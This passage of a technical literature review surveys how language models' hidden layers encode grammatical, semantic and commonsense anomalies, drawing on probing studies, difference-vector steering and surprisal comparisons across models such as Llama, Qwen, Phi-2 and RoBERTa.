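*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024), also led by Linyang He, compared grammar with knowledge of concepts. It probed the base and chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The English grammatical pairs came from BLiMP, and the conceptual pairs came from COMPS, a collection of 49,340 pairs such as "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture".

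The sentence about the cup is closer to a commonsense anomaly than to a semantic one, because its verb does not require a living subject and only knowledge of what people do with cups and whisks makes it odd. In Llama 2, the probes did much better on conceptual pairs when the wrong object was chosen at random than when it was more closely related to the right one.

To find out how much the probe could learn without the model's help, the researchers replaced each sentence's hidden state with a random vector and trained the same kind of probe. If *s* is the score with real hidden states and *r* the score with random vectors, the corrected score is:

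corrected score = s · (1 + (0.5 − r)/0.5) = s · (2 − 2r)

If the probe scores 0.90 with hidden states and 0.50 with random vectors, the correction leaves the 0.90 unchanged. If it scores 0.60 with random vectors, the correction lowers the 0.90 to 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72.

This correction guards against only some shortcuts. A repeated sentence keeps the same random vector, so the baseline can show whether the probe is memorising whole sentences. But different sentences about cups get unrelated vectors, so the baseline would not detect a probe that had only learned that "cup" is often the wrong answer. The correction should also have little effect on the order of the layers, because random vectors should give about the same score at every layer. If they do, the correction multiplies a task's whole curve by nearly the same number and barely changes its shape.

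He and colleagues defined the saturation layer as the first layer at which a score reaches 95 percent of its peak. They averaged it over 12 grammatical tasks and 4 conceptual ones. In all six models, the saturation layer and the layer with the best score were both generally higher for concepts than for grammar. Further training for chat made almost no difference to either kind of probe.

The distance between the layers where grammar and concepts reach saturation varies with the model and the language. Llama 3 needed significantly fewer layers than Llama 2 to reach saturation on concepts, while the base versions did not differ significantly on grammar. *XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended the conceptual pairs to 17 languages and found that languages with more complex word forms required deeper layers.

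This is the most direct support for the order in newer models, but one weakness is that the grammatical and conceptual sentences come from different collections, so they differ in vocabulary and structure as well as in the kind of anomaly. By contrast, Osterhout and Nicol's sentences, which Bai Li and colleagues used, put "eating" and "bake" in the same sentence frame.

Probing the last token may also affect the result. In "The cats annoys Tim", the agreement error is complete at "annoys", before the last word. In the sentence about the cup, the error becomes clear only near the end. The probe measures when evidence of the error reaches the last token, which may be later than when the model first responds to the error.

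### Could the strength of the anomaly explain the difference?

The alternative explanation for RoBERTa's order was that a single signal is stronger for some anomalies than for others. Measuring each task against its own peak gives low-scoring tasks a lower threshold, but this may not rule the explanation out, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent and a strong signal therefore reaches its ceiling early.

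Suppose the signal grows steadily through a model with 32 layers, and accuracy follows the bell curve:

accuracy at layer L = Φ(k · L/32)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the signal's strength into an accuracy between 0.5 and 1, and *k* is the strength at the last layer. If *k* is 4 for grammatical errors, accuracy peaks at almost 1 and passes 95 percent of that peak at layer 14. If *k* is 1 for conceptual errors, accuracy peaks at about 0.84 and passes 95 percent of that peak at layer 27. Accuracy therefore saturates 13 layers later for conceptual errors, even though both signals grow in the same way.

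The Llama and Qwen results follow this general pattern. The probes scored higher on grammar than on concepts in all six models, and they averaged about 97 percent on syntax in the last layer. Conceptual errors could therefore saturate later because the task is harder, rather than because the models process them in a separate, later stage.

### Semantic anomalies in Phi-2

*In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) tested clearer violations of selectional restrictions in Phi-2, a left-to-right model with 2.7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The 1,520 test sentences were built from a single template, and half were anomalous. In a typical pair, "The baker near the school bakes" ends with either "bread" or "sunlight".

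The area under the curve (AUC) measures the probe's performance as the probability that it scores a randomly chosen anomalous sentence higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was reliably above 0.5 only in layers 18 to 30 and peaked at 0.723 in layer 22. This agrees with the RoBERTa result, in which most semantic anomalies appeared from about layer 9 of 12.

However, the probe received only one number for each sentence at each layer, the average of all the values in all the tokens' hidden states. This average discards most of the information in a hidden state. Suppose normal sentences had the hidden state (3, −3) and anomalous ones (−3, 3). A linear probe given the full hidden states could separate them perfectly, but both average to 0. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou also tried the median, the variance and two measures of the distribution's shape. None of these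 improved on the average, but they too ignore which value belongs to which coordinate.

The probe's failure before layer 18 is therefore weak evidence that the earlier layers lack information about the anomaly. *Excess Separability* (2026) states that a negative result shows only that a linear probe cannot read the property at the chosen point. This result shows even less, because the probe did not have access to the full hidden state.

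A separate measurement suggests that the early layers may differ after all. The participation ratio estimates how many directions the hidden states vary in:

participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² / sum of the squared variances

The variances are measured along the principal directions of the data. Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2, while variances of 1 and 0.01 give about 1.02. In layers 1 to 6, the ratio was higher for anomalous sentences, with the largest difference, 1.9, at layer 5. Nouns like "sunlight" and "bread" differ in many ways besides their fit with the verb, so the higher ratio may come from the difference in vocabulary rather than an early response to the anomaly.

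The study also didn't test sentences with grammatical errors. Even if semantic anomalies first have an effect at layer 18, a missing verb ending might first have one there too. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou acknowledge that the anomaly was always the last word, that they tested only one model, and that words shared between the training and test sentences could have influenced the results.

### Other comparisons of layers

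A much larger model shows a similar division in ordinary sentences. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) reports tests on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The researchers compared about 2,000 sentences with partners that had either the same sequence of parts of speech or the same meaning, rather than training probes to find the layers. For example, "A clever fox hid behind a bush" has the same parts of speech as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn". They checked whether sentences that were close neighbours in one set had partners that were close neighbours in the other. Their score is 1 when the nearest neighbours match and 0 when the two sets are unrelated.

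When Acevedo and colleagues joined the hidden states of each sentence's last six tokens, the score for matching grammar stayed above 0.7 in every layer. The score for paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central ones and lower again at the last. Syntax was therefore present from the start and remained present when meaning became prominent. They say that this only partially confirms the pipeline. Results were broadly the same with Qwen2 and Gemma 3, although meaning became prominent earlier in Gemma 3. Many words have a usual part of speech, so some of the early similarity in grammar may come from the words themselves rather than from an analysis of the sentence.

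Information about word endings is also available early. Michael Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models, including BERT, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. In English, linear probes identified inflectional features such as plural or past tense with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 throughout the layers. A model could therefore compare the endings of "casseroles" and "disgusts" in its early layers, but this result doesn't show that it detects the mismatch there.

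An intervention inside GPT-2 gives less support for the order. Hardy and Padó switched off features that were more active in unacceptable sentences, testing layers 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of the way through each model. For each grammatical phenomenon, they selected the layer that met the most of their criteria for a violation detector. In GPT-2 this was layer 10 for subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement and selectional restrictions, so the features they found for grammatical and semantic anomalies had their clearest effects at the same depth. However, the comparison is coarse because it covers only four depths, and the method locates features that influence the output, which may not be where an anomaly first becomes detectable.

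### What probe accuracy leaves open

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a control task that gives each word an arbitrary label, to detect probes that learn the task by themselves. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If two probes both score 0.95 on the real task, but one scores 0.40 on the control task and the other 0.90, their selectivities are 0.55 and 0.05. Li and Subramani found that accurate probes for inflection had selectivities of about 0.4 to 0.6. Probes for a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", were also very accurate in the early layers, but their selectivity was close to zero. More powerful, nonlinear probes were slightly more accurate on dictionary forms but less selective.

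*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell sharply when a model with random weights replaced the trained one, so control tasks measure the hidden states as well as the probe. This could distort comparisons between layers. Early hidden states still identify individual words well, so a probe can more easily memorise arbitrary labels for those words, which lowers selectivity in the early layers. Grammatical information might then seem to emerge later than it does.

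Probes can also rely on superficial cues. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) studied probes that identify which words are grammatically linked. The probes favoured words that were close together, and putting three words between a subject and its verb lowered accuracy by about 0.4. Ungrammatical verb forms also interfered with the probes. But the predictability of the words made little difference, so the probes were not simply measuring surprisal. Similarly, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes trained on plausible sentences lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on implausible ones.

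A probe may correctly detect information that has no effect on what the model does. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that the accuracy of syntax probes did not predict models' scores on BLiMP, even for subject-verb agreement.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, examined this difference with sentences like "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". Mary is the one who leaves in the first, and John in the second. A shortcut that picks the nearest noun gives the right answer for "told" and the wrong one for "promised". The researchers wrote 48 such items in English, Chinese and German and tested seven models by comparing the probabilities of the two answers to a prompt, applying the logit lens to the inner layers, and training linear probes.

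The largest difference occurred in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, on questions about sentences of the "promised" type. The model answered correctly 25 percent of the time, while the logit lens reached 66.7 percent and the best probe 90.3 percent. When a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters had to choose a paraphrase, it was also right for only 58.3 percent of these sentences, although a probe recovered the correct person every time.

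Lu and colleagues then tested the probes on verbs left out of training, to check whether the probes had merely memorised verbs. For the "promised" type, only the probes on the largest model passed. Much of the smaller models' apparent knowledge was probably a link between particular verbs and answers. The reported probe scores are also optimistic for a set of 48 items, because they are the best over many layers and combinations of tokens.

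Another experiment replaced hidden states one layer at a time to find where this would correct the answer. In base models, the replacement worked best at the layer from which the probe read the answer. In models further trained to follow instructions, it worked best about ten layers later. Pushing the hidden states along the direction the probe had found had no effect. The test sentences were not anomalous, but the result applies to anomalies too, because the layer where a probe detects an error may not be the layer where the model uses that information.

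The layer at which a property appears also depends on the criterion. Suppose a probe's accuracy is 0.60 at layer 4 and 0.88 at layer 10, and peaks at 0.92 at layer 18. The property appears at layer 4 if the criterion is above-chance accuracy, at layer 10 if it is 95 percent of the peak, and at layer 18 if it is the peak itself. Different criteria may explain why GPT-2 XL nears its maximum on grammar about a third of the way up its layers, while *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) finds that middle layers generally work best.

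### Which parts of the order are replicated?

The best-supported finding is that information about grammar becomes readable in earlier layers than information about meaning. Two different methods suggest this: probes on Llama and Qwen, and comparisons of sentences in DeepSeek-V3. But grammatical information persists in the later layers, so the evidence favours overlapping ranges of layers over a sequence of separate stages.

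The position of semantic anomalies is less certain. They have a visible effect in the later layers of both Phi-2 and RoBERTa, but an average of the hidden states is too crude a measure to rule out an earlier effect. GPT-2's features for agreement errors and selectional restrictions showed no difference in depth. A stronger test would put syntactic and semantic anomalies into the same sentences, as Osterhout and Nicol did, and apply the same probe to the full hidden states of a newer model.

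Probes can detect commonsense anomalies. Probes on Llama and Qwen could distinguish a whisk from a cup as a tool for adding air, whereas commonsense anomalies left layerwise surprisal in RoBERTa almost unchanged. The models and sentences differ, but probes can also detect changes that layerwise surprisal can miss because they stay within the normal range of hidden states.

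## Do models represent commonsense violations internally?

Newer models represent commonsense violations internally, at least those with about 2 billion parameters or more. Researchers can use their hidden states to tell ordinary events from unusual ones, and unusual events from impossible ones. In 2021, by contrast, commonsense anomalies barely changed RoBERTa's layerwise surprisal. Layerwise surprisal is probably a poor way to detect such anomalies, but the result may also be partly due to RoBERTa being much smaller than the newer models.

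### From improbable to inconceivable

Commonsense anomalies range from the slightly odd to the physically impossible. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) divides this range using 70 sets of event descriptions, each completing one phrase in four ways. For example, chilling a drink using ice is probable, and using snow is improbable but would work. Using fire is impossible because it breaks the laws of physics. Using yesterday is inconceivable because yesterday is not a physical thing and the phrase describes no event in any possible world.

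Under Li and colleagues' definitions, the inconceivable descriptions are semantic anomalies, and the improbable and impossible ones are commonsense anomalies. A few items are hard to classify this way. For example, washing your hair with a rainbow counts as impossible, but it may also violate a selectional restriction if "wash" requires a liquid.

Hu and colleagues asked 149 people to label the descriptions as probable, improbable, impossible or nonsense. Another 50 people rated how likely the events were, from 0 to 100.

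| Class | Example | Kind of anomaly | Labels matching the class | Mean likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Chilling a drink using ice | None | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | Chilling a drink using snow | Commonsense | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | Chilling a drink using fire | Commonsense | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | Chilling a drink using yesterday | Semantic | 83% | 4.2 |

When people's labels differed from the researchers', they usually chose a neighbouring class. For example, they called improbable events probable 36 percent of the time and impossible events nonsense 24 percent of the time.

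People's likelihood ratings for impossible and inconceivable events were statistically indistinguishable, although they usually labeled the two classes differently. This counts against the idea that people call an event inconceivable just because its likelihood falls below a very low threshold. They may instead notice a type error, as a computer program does when asked for the square root of "dog". Hu and colleagues leave open the possibility that people do have a finer sense of likelihood near zero, but that the rating scale did not capture it.

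Hu and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3, with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters. In every model, the average surprisal of the ending rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable, and was highest for ungrammatical endings, such as "chilling a drink using onto".

Word frequency cannot explain this order. The inconceivable endings are more frequent in ordinary text than the other grammatical endings, which should have lowered their surprisal. A simpler model, based on counts of word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text, failed to separate the four classes, so the neural models must have learned more than which words appear together.

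### When word probabilities mislead

Comparisons of individual sentences show that surprisal can be a very poor measure of how far an event departs from reality, although these averages might suggest that it is a good one.

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five models, from BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT. In their largest set of sentences, they made events implausible by swapping the two participants. "The teacher bought the laptop" became "The laptop bought the teacher", and "The nanny tutored the boy" became "The boy tutored the nanny". They describe most events like the laptop one as impossible, but these sentences are semantic anomalies because buying requires a living subject, whereas the reversed tutoring sentence is a commonsense anomaly.

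The models gave the plausible sentence the higher probability in 93 to 98 percent of the pairs like the one about the laptop, but in only 74 to 84 percent of those like the one about the nanny. People's average ratings were higher for the plausible sentence in 100 percent of the first kind of pair and 95 percent of the second. The models may have done worse on the second kind partly because the contrast is subtler, since people also saw a smaller difference in plausibility between the two sentences about the nanny. Larger models did better on the second kind, but even MPT remained below the human level.

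The plausible sentence in these pairs always describes a typical event, so a model could succeed by favouring whatever is typical. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, removed that advantage. They took English sentences from an earlier study of human readers and varied the last word. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the…" can end in five ways:

- "doctor", which is possible, typical and related to the context
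- "patient", which is possible and related but atypical
- "guest", which is possible but atypical and unrelated
- "medication", which is impossible but related
- "stamp", which is impossible and unrelated

A model was correct when it gave the possible sentence the higher probability. Michaelov and colleagues tested models from ten families on 154 pairs for each comparison. The table shows the accuracy of two of these models, with each kind of pair labeled by the words from the example.

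| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Stamp | 100% | 100% |
| Doctor | Medication | 98.1% | 93.5% |
| Patient | Stamp | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Patient | Medication | 79.4% | 72.9% |
| Guest | Stamp | 79.4% | 74.8% |
| Guest | Medication | 31.0% | 16.8% |

Both models did well when the possible ending was typical. They did much worse than guessing when the possible ending was unrelated to the context and the impossible one was related. Across all the models, accuracy on this comparison ranged from about 17 to 43 percent in English. In Mandarin, which had only 57 pairs, it ranged from 22 to 50 percent.

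The models therefore weight association so heavily that it can override whether an event is possible. Michaelov and colleagues tracked ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. Accuracy improved on the other comparisons, but no model, whatever its size, rose above chance on this one.

The impossible endings all violate the requirement that a discoverer be alive, so "medication" creates a semantic anomaly, while "guest" creates at most a mild commonsense one. Yet surprisal is higher for "guest". This doesn't contradict the results for snow, fire and yesterday, because Hu and colleagues did not deliberately choose impossible endings that were more closely associated with the context than the possible ones.

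### Building a difference vector

A model's hidden states might still distinguish possible from impossible events when its word probabilities do not. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, tested this with difference vectors, which they built from the 70 sets of event descriptions. For the distinction between probable and impossible events, the procedure is:

1. Take a minimal pair, such as "Someone baked a cake inside an oven." and "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer."
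2. Run each sentence through the model separately and record the hidden state of the final full stop at one layer.
3. Subtract the impossible sentence's hidden state from the probable sentence's.
4. Average the results over all the pairs.

In symbols, the difference vector v is:

v = mean of (h₊ − h₋)

Here h₊ is the hidden state of the probable sentence and h₋ is that of the impossible one. Averaging tends to cancel differences specific to cakes or drinks and keeps any difference that recurs in every pair.

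To classify a new pair, the researchers multiply each number in a sentence's hidden state by the matching number in v and add up the results (the dot product). They label the sentence with the larger total as the probable one. For example, if v is (2, −1) and the two hidden states are (3, 1) and (1, 4), the totals are 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, so they label the first sentence probable.

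The four classes form six pairs, and each pair has its own vector. To choose the layer for each vector, Lepori and colleagues built the vector from four-fifths of the sentence pairs and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every sentence pair had been used for testing. They then rebuilt the vector at the best layer from all the sentence pairs.

### Hidden states compared with sentence probability

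Lepori and colleagues also tested the vectors on three other collections of sentences, because a vector that works only on sentences like those used to build it could reflect a quirk of those sentences. One collection describes events that are impossible for different reasons, such as being born with two wings. Another contains the sentences Kauf and colleagues made by swapping participants. The third is where Michaelov and colleagues got the English sentences on which their models failed.

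In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the difference vectors matched or outperformed sentence probability for every distinction the collections could test. They also beat random directions and the main directions in which the hidden states vary.

The clearest contrast came from sentences that set association against possibility, such as "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" and the same sentence ending in "microscope". Sentence probability was systematically wrong on these pairs, while the difference vectors separated them reliably. The models' hidden states therefore contained information that their word probabilities obscured. (The main directions of variation also did well on these pairs, but not on those with swapped participants.)

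None of the three collections contains both impossible and inconceivable events, so it is unknown how well the vector that distinguishes them works on new kinds of sentences.

In models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the vectors worked less well, and sentence probability was better at separating probable from inconceivable events. These smaller models were four versions of GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2. The vectors did work in larger versions of Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, so model age alone doesn't explain the difference. The exact size threshold is uncertain because no tested model was between GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the smallest Gemma 2, with about 2 billion.

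One possible reason for the smaller models' difficulty is that the inconceivable endings in the original 70 sets are abstract or non-physical, such as "yesterday", "applause" and "a sigh", while the other endings are mostly concrete. A vector could separate them by detecting abstract words, without registering a clash with the rest of the sentence. That would not help with "The laptop bought the teacher", which contains the same concrete words as its acceptable partner. Lepori and colleagues similarly conclude that the smaller models have no single direction covering violations of both animacy and concreteness. The larger models succeed on the swapped sentences, so their vectors capture more than whether a word is abstract.

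### The order of the distinctions

Lepori and colleagues also measured how well the vectors worked at each layer of the larger models, this time only on the original 70 sets. The distinctions appeared in this order:

1. Inconceivable events separated from all the others.
2. Probable events separated from impossible ones.
3. Probable events separated from improbable ones.
4. Improbable events separated from impossible ones.

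The same order appeared as models grew larger and during OLMo 2's training. Hu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in an earlier OLMo model, where improbable and impossible events were also the last to differ in surprisal.

Semantic anomalies became detectable in earlier layers than commonsense anomalies, as they did in RoBERTa. However, the early detection of inconceivable events is weaker evidence than it seems, because the vector might separate "yesterday" from "ice" by abstractness alone. It could do this before the model represents how either word fits with chilling a drink. No such shortcut is obvious for separating "snow" from "fire".

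The rest of the order could again reflect the strength of the contrast, since ice and fire differ more in plausibility than ice and snow do.

### Agreement with people's judgments

The researchers' labels don't distinguish between events in the same class, but people disagree about how to classify many events. Lepori and colleagues tested whether hidden states could predict this disagreement. They calculated the dot product of each sentence's hidden state with three of the vectors: probable versus improbable, improbable versus impossible, and impossible versus inconceivable. They then used a regression model to predict from these three numbers how people's answers would be divided. For each sentence, they fitted the model to all the others.

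The table compares the share of people who called an event possible with the shares predicted from Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters.

| Event | People | Predicted from difference vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
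| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Sentence probability was about the same for cleaning a cloud as for cleaning a road, and for staying awake for five years as for five hours. The difference vectors matched people's answers much more closely, including their disagreement about staying awake for five days.

These are selected examples, but the vectors also did better than sentence probability across all three collections of human judgments. The vectors supplied three numbers to the regression, while sentence probability supplied only one. This advantage cannot fully explain the result, because three random directions and three main directions of variation both did worse than the vectors.

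Lepori and colleagues then compared the vectors with people's ratings of other properties. The vector for probable versus improbable events corresponded closely to how likely people thought the events were. The vector for impossible versus inconceivable events corresponded mainly to how easily people could picture a sentence and whether it made them think of physical objects or places. The researchers suggest that people may use imagination to tell the impossible from the inconceivable. But the vector would also match these ratings if it mostly separated concrete words from abstract ones.

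### Changing the output with the vectors

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect a model's output by adding them to the hidden states during text generation, a method called steering. They gave 30 sentence beginnings to Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), and added a difference vector, multiplied by five, at every token position in the chosen layer of each model.

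Without steering, Gemma 2 continued "Someone fed the child with a" with phrases such as "spoon" and "bottle of milk". Steering towards impossible events produced continuations such as "song", "video game" and "snake". Steering towards inconceivable events produced "smile" and "team". Other attempts failed. When the researchers steered Llama 3.2 towards inconceivable ways to hit a ball, its continuations still included "bat" and "club".

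They also used the unsteered model to measure the surprisal of the new text. Surprisal was lowest without steering and rose as they steered towards improbable, impossible and then inconceivable events. This is preliminary evidence that the vectors can influence the output in the intended way.

However, surprisal would also rise if steering simply disrupted the model, and some of the steered text contained fragments of formatting code. The comparison was with unsteered text, not with text produced by adding random vectors of the same length. That control would show how much of the effect depends on the vectors' direction. If the vector for inconceivable events is longer than the others, that alone could make it more disruptive.

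Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found a stronger effect with a related vector. To compute it, they asked models whether statements such as "Some dogs are canines" and "Some dogs are cats" were true, then subtracted the mean hidden state for statements the model judged false from the mean for those it judged true. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, adding or subtracting this vector at late layers reversed almost all of the model's judgments, but doing so at early layers reversed almost none.

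"Plausible" here means factually true, which is narrower than likely to happen. The researchers also recorded the hidden states just before the model answered, so the vector may partly represent the answer rather than the model's assessment of the event. The vector also changed judgments about whether arguments were logically valid, which is separate from whether their conclusions were true, so it doesn't affect the output by altering plausibility alone.

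### Why did layerwise surprisal find so little?

Layerwise surprisal measures how unusual a hidden state is overall, while a difference vector shows only which side of a particular direction the state lies on. A calculation shows how far the two measures can diverge.

Suppose an anomaly moves a token's hidden state from x to x + δ. With the mean μ and covariance Σ of ordinary text, the token's score G changes by:

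change in G = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) + ½ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

The term δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) depends on where the hidden state started. It is positive if δ points away from the centre of the Gaussian and negative if δ points back towards it, so it tends to cancel out over many sentences. The other term, ½ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, is always positive, but it is very small when δ is small compared with how much hidden states ordinarily vary in that direction. The difference-vector score changes by δ · v wherever the hidden state started.

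Suppose the anomaly causes the same shift in every pair, with a Mahalanobis length of 0.2, and the control sentences follow the fitted Gaussian. G rises by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The surprisal gap is therefore only 0.1, and the anomalous sentence has the higher score about 54 percent of the time. A difference vector built from the same pairs would classify every pair correctly. Real anomalies do not cause uniform shifts, so the difference vector's advantage would be smaller in practice.

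*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) reports a small experiment with Gemma 3 that used 85 prompts, including contradictions such as a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. A linear probe at layer 18 separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where guessing would give 0.5. Yet the different kinds of statement formed no clear clusters in a plot of the two main directions of variation, which shows that a probe can detect differences that such a plot does not reveal. The coherent statements were all specially written controls, so the probe may have picked up some other difference between the groups.

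Evidence from older models also suggests that the method missed some information about plausibility. RoBERTa's word predictions usually favoured typical participants over atypical ones, even where its layerwise surprisal was at chance. Kauf and colleagues trained probes on the layers of several models, including larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and concluded that plausibility is an organising dimension of their hidden states. Like difference vectors, these probes relied on labelled examples.

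Model size may also matter. The base version of RoBERTa has about 125 million parameters, far fewer than models needed before difference vectors worked reliably on new kinds of sentences. A small model could represent the plausibility of particular events without having a single direction that covers many kinds of events. RoBERTa was also trained to fill in masked words, while all of Lepori and colleagues' models were trained to predict the next word, most of them on much more text.

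The stimuli also differed. Most of the commonsense anomalies in the 2021 study are improbable rather than impossible, such as prosecutors accusing sheriffs or a customer serving a waitress. A hamster lifting a backpack is impossible, and the set containing that example was the only commonsense set on which RoBERTa's layerwise surprisal did better than chance, though it had very few pairs. Many of the 2021 sentences also concern social roles, which context can easily reverse. Hu and colleagues make a similar point about an example in which a boy tutors a nanny, and suggest that their own physical examples are easier for models because the contrasts are sharper.

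Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- Applying both methods to the same hidden states of RoBERTa, using the 70 sets about snow, fire and yesterday. If difference vectors worked on new pairs and layerwise surprisal did not, the method would be responsible.
- Repeating the comparison on the Pythia models, which learned from the same text but differ in size. If both methods improved together as the models grew, size would be a better explanation.
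- Training a masked-word model and a next-word model of the same size on the same text, to isolate the effect of the training task.
- Testing the larger models on the 2021 sentences. If difference vectors failed there but succeeded on the newer sentences, the stimuli would account for at least part of the disagreement.

Researchers could also calculate the Mahalanobis length of the difference vectors at each layer. A short vector that still classified new pairs accurately would show that the anomaly causes a consistent change within the normal range of hidden states.

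## Are grammatical and semantic anomalies separate signals in a model?

Larger models seem to represent grammaticality separately from most other properties that make a sentence more or less acceptable. A probe trained on grammatical errors often detects other grammatical errors, but it seldom separates sentences by plausibility, truth or similar properties. Whether the models also separate grammaticality from semantic anomalies is less certain, because few of the test sets contrast semantically anomalous sentences with normal ones.

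The order in which grammatical and semantic anomalies become detectable across layers doesn't show that their signals are separate, because a single general signal of oddness would produce the same order if grammatical errors triggered it more strongly. Finding a difference vector between plausible and implausible sentences doesn't show this either, because the same vector might also distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

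Researchers can test whether the signals are separate by training a probe on one kind of anomaly and applying it, unchanged, to another. Suppose a grammatical error moves a hidden state by (−2, 0) and a semantic anomaly moves it by (0, −2). Subtracting the ungrammatical state from the grammatical one gives a difference vector of (2, 0), which can serve as the probe. A grammatical error lowers the hidden state's dot product with this vector by 4, but a semantic anomaly leaves it unchanged, so the probe does not transfer. If the semantic anomaly instead moved the hidden state by (−1, 0), a weaker shift in the same direction as the grammatical error, it would lower the dot product by 2 and the probe could detect it.

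The test is more informative when a probe is trained on each type of anomaly and tested on the other. A probe trained on grammatical errors might miss semantic anomalies only because they produce a weaker version of the same signal. In that case, a probe trained on semantic anomalies would find the same direction and should detect grammatical errors easily.

### Surprisal as a single scale

A model's output probabilities reduce every kind of oddness to one number. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested whether grammatical errors stand out on this scale. They wrote 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the ending of each in four ways:

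- "cold beer", which is normal but a less frequent phrase
- "water cold", which is ungrammatical
- "cold tears", which is drinkable but strange, and so close to a commonsense anomaly
- "cold laptops", which is a semantic anomaly because nobody can drink a laptop

In all eight models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, the semantic anomaly raised surprisal more than the ungrammatical ending did, by an average of 2.3 to 4.7 units. The researchers had expected the ungrammatical ending to raise it most. The strange but possible ending had about the same effect as the ungrammatical one in seven models and a larger effect in the eighth. All three odd endings were clearly more surprising on average than "cold beer", but the values for individual sentences overlapped heavily.

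Leivada and colleagues conclude that a language model's probabilities do not reliably distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical language. They compare surprisal to a diner's grimace, which could equally mean that a dish has too much salt or too much oregano. If an experiment varied only the salt, the grimace would look like a reliable test for salt.

We would expect this result from Hu and colleagues' formula for string probability. "A glass of water cold" expresses a common message with a grammatical error, while "a glass of cold laptops" is grammatical but expresses a very rare message. If that message is rare enough, its rarity raises surprisal more than the error does, as in the example of the moons.

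Hu and colleagues had already answered an earlier form of the criticism, that if a model knows grammar, a single probability threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones. They argue that no such threshold should exist, because the messages that sentences convey differ so much in probability. Within matched pairs of sentences, however, the models' differences in log probability correlated with differences in people's acceptability ratings. Both groups agree that high surprisal alone does not show what is wrong with a sentence.

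The experiment also tested only one grammatical error, an adjective placed after its noun. Leivada and colleagues point out that this order is normal in Spanish, which multilingual models have also learned. Agreement errors might have produced a different result. The overlap is in the model's output, and a model could combine several separate internal signals into one probability.

### A general direction for grammar

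In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Jane Li and Najoung Kim looked for a grammaticality signal in 25 models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen3 families, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe is a difference vector θ, computed from the final hidden layer, that points from ungrammatical sentences towards grammatical ones.

The researchers centre the hidden states, then classify a sentence with hidden state x as grammatical if θ · x > 0. Each probe normally uses 1,600 sentences, and they repeated the procedure 100 times with different samples. They also built probes from randomly shuffled labels. A probe succeeds on a test set if its accuracy is significantly higher than that of the shuffled probes, and by at least 5 percentage points, so an accuracy of only 55 or 60 percent can count as success.

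In the main transfer experiment, Jane Li and Kim used 40 BLiMP sets that mark the word at which the ungrammatical sentence goes wrong. They trained a probe on each set and tested it on all 40, giving 1,600 combinations per model. On average, 55.9 percent of the combinations succeeded. Leaving out combinations whose training and test sets shared a grammatical phenomenon, such as subject-verb agreement, lowered the success rate by only 2.2 percentage points at the end of the sentence.

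The probes also worked at the word that caused the error, but not at the word just before it, where the two sentences were still equally grammatical, so they were probably not detecting some other difference between the sets. Probes transferred somewhat better between sets with similar vocabulary and sentence lengths, but after the researchers controlled for this, accuracy was still well above that of the shuffled probes.

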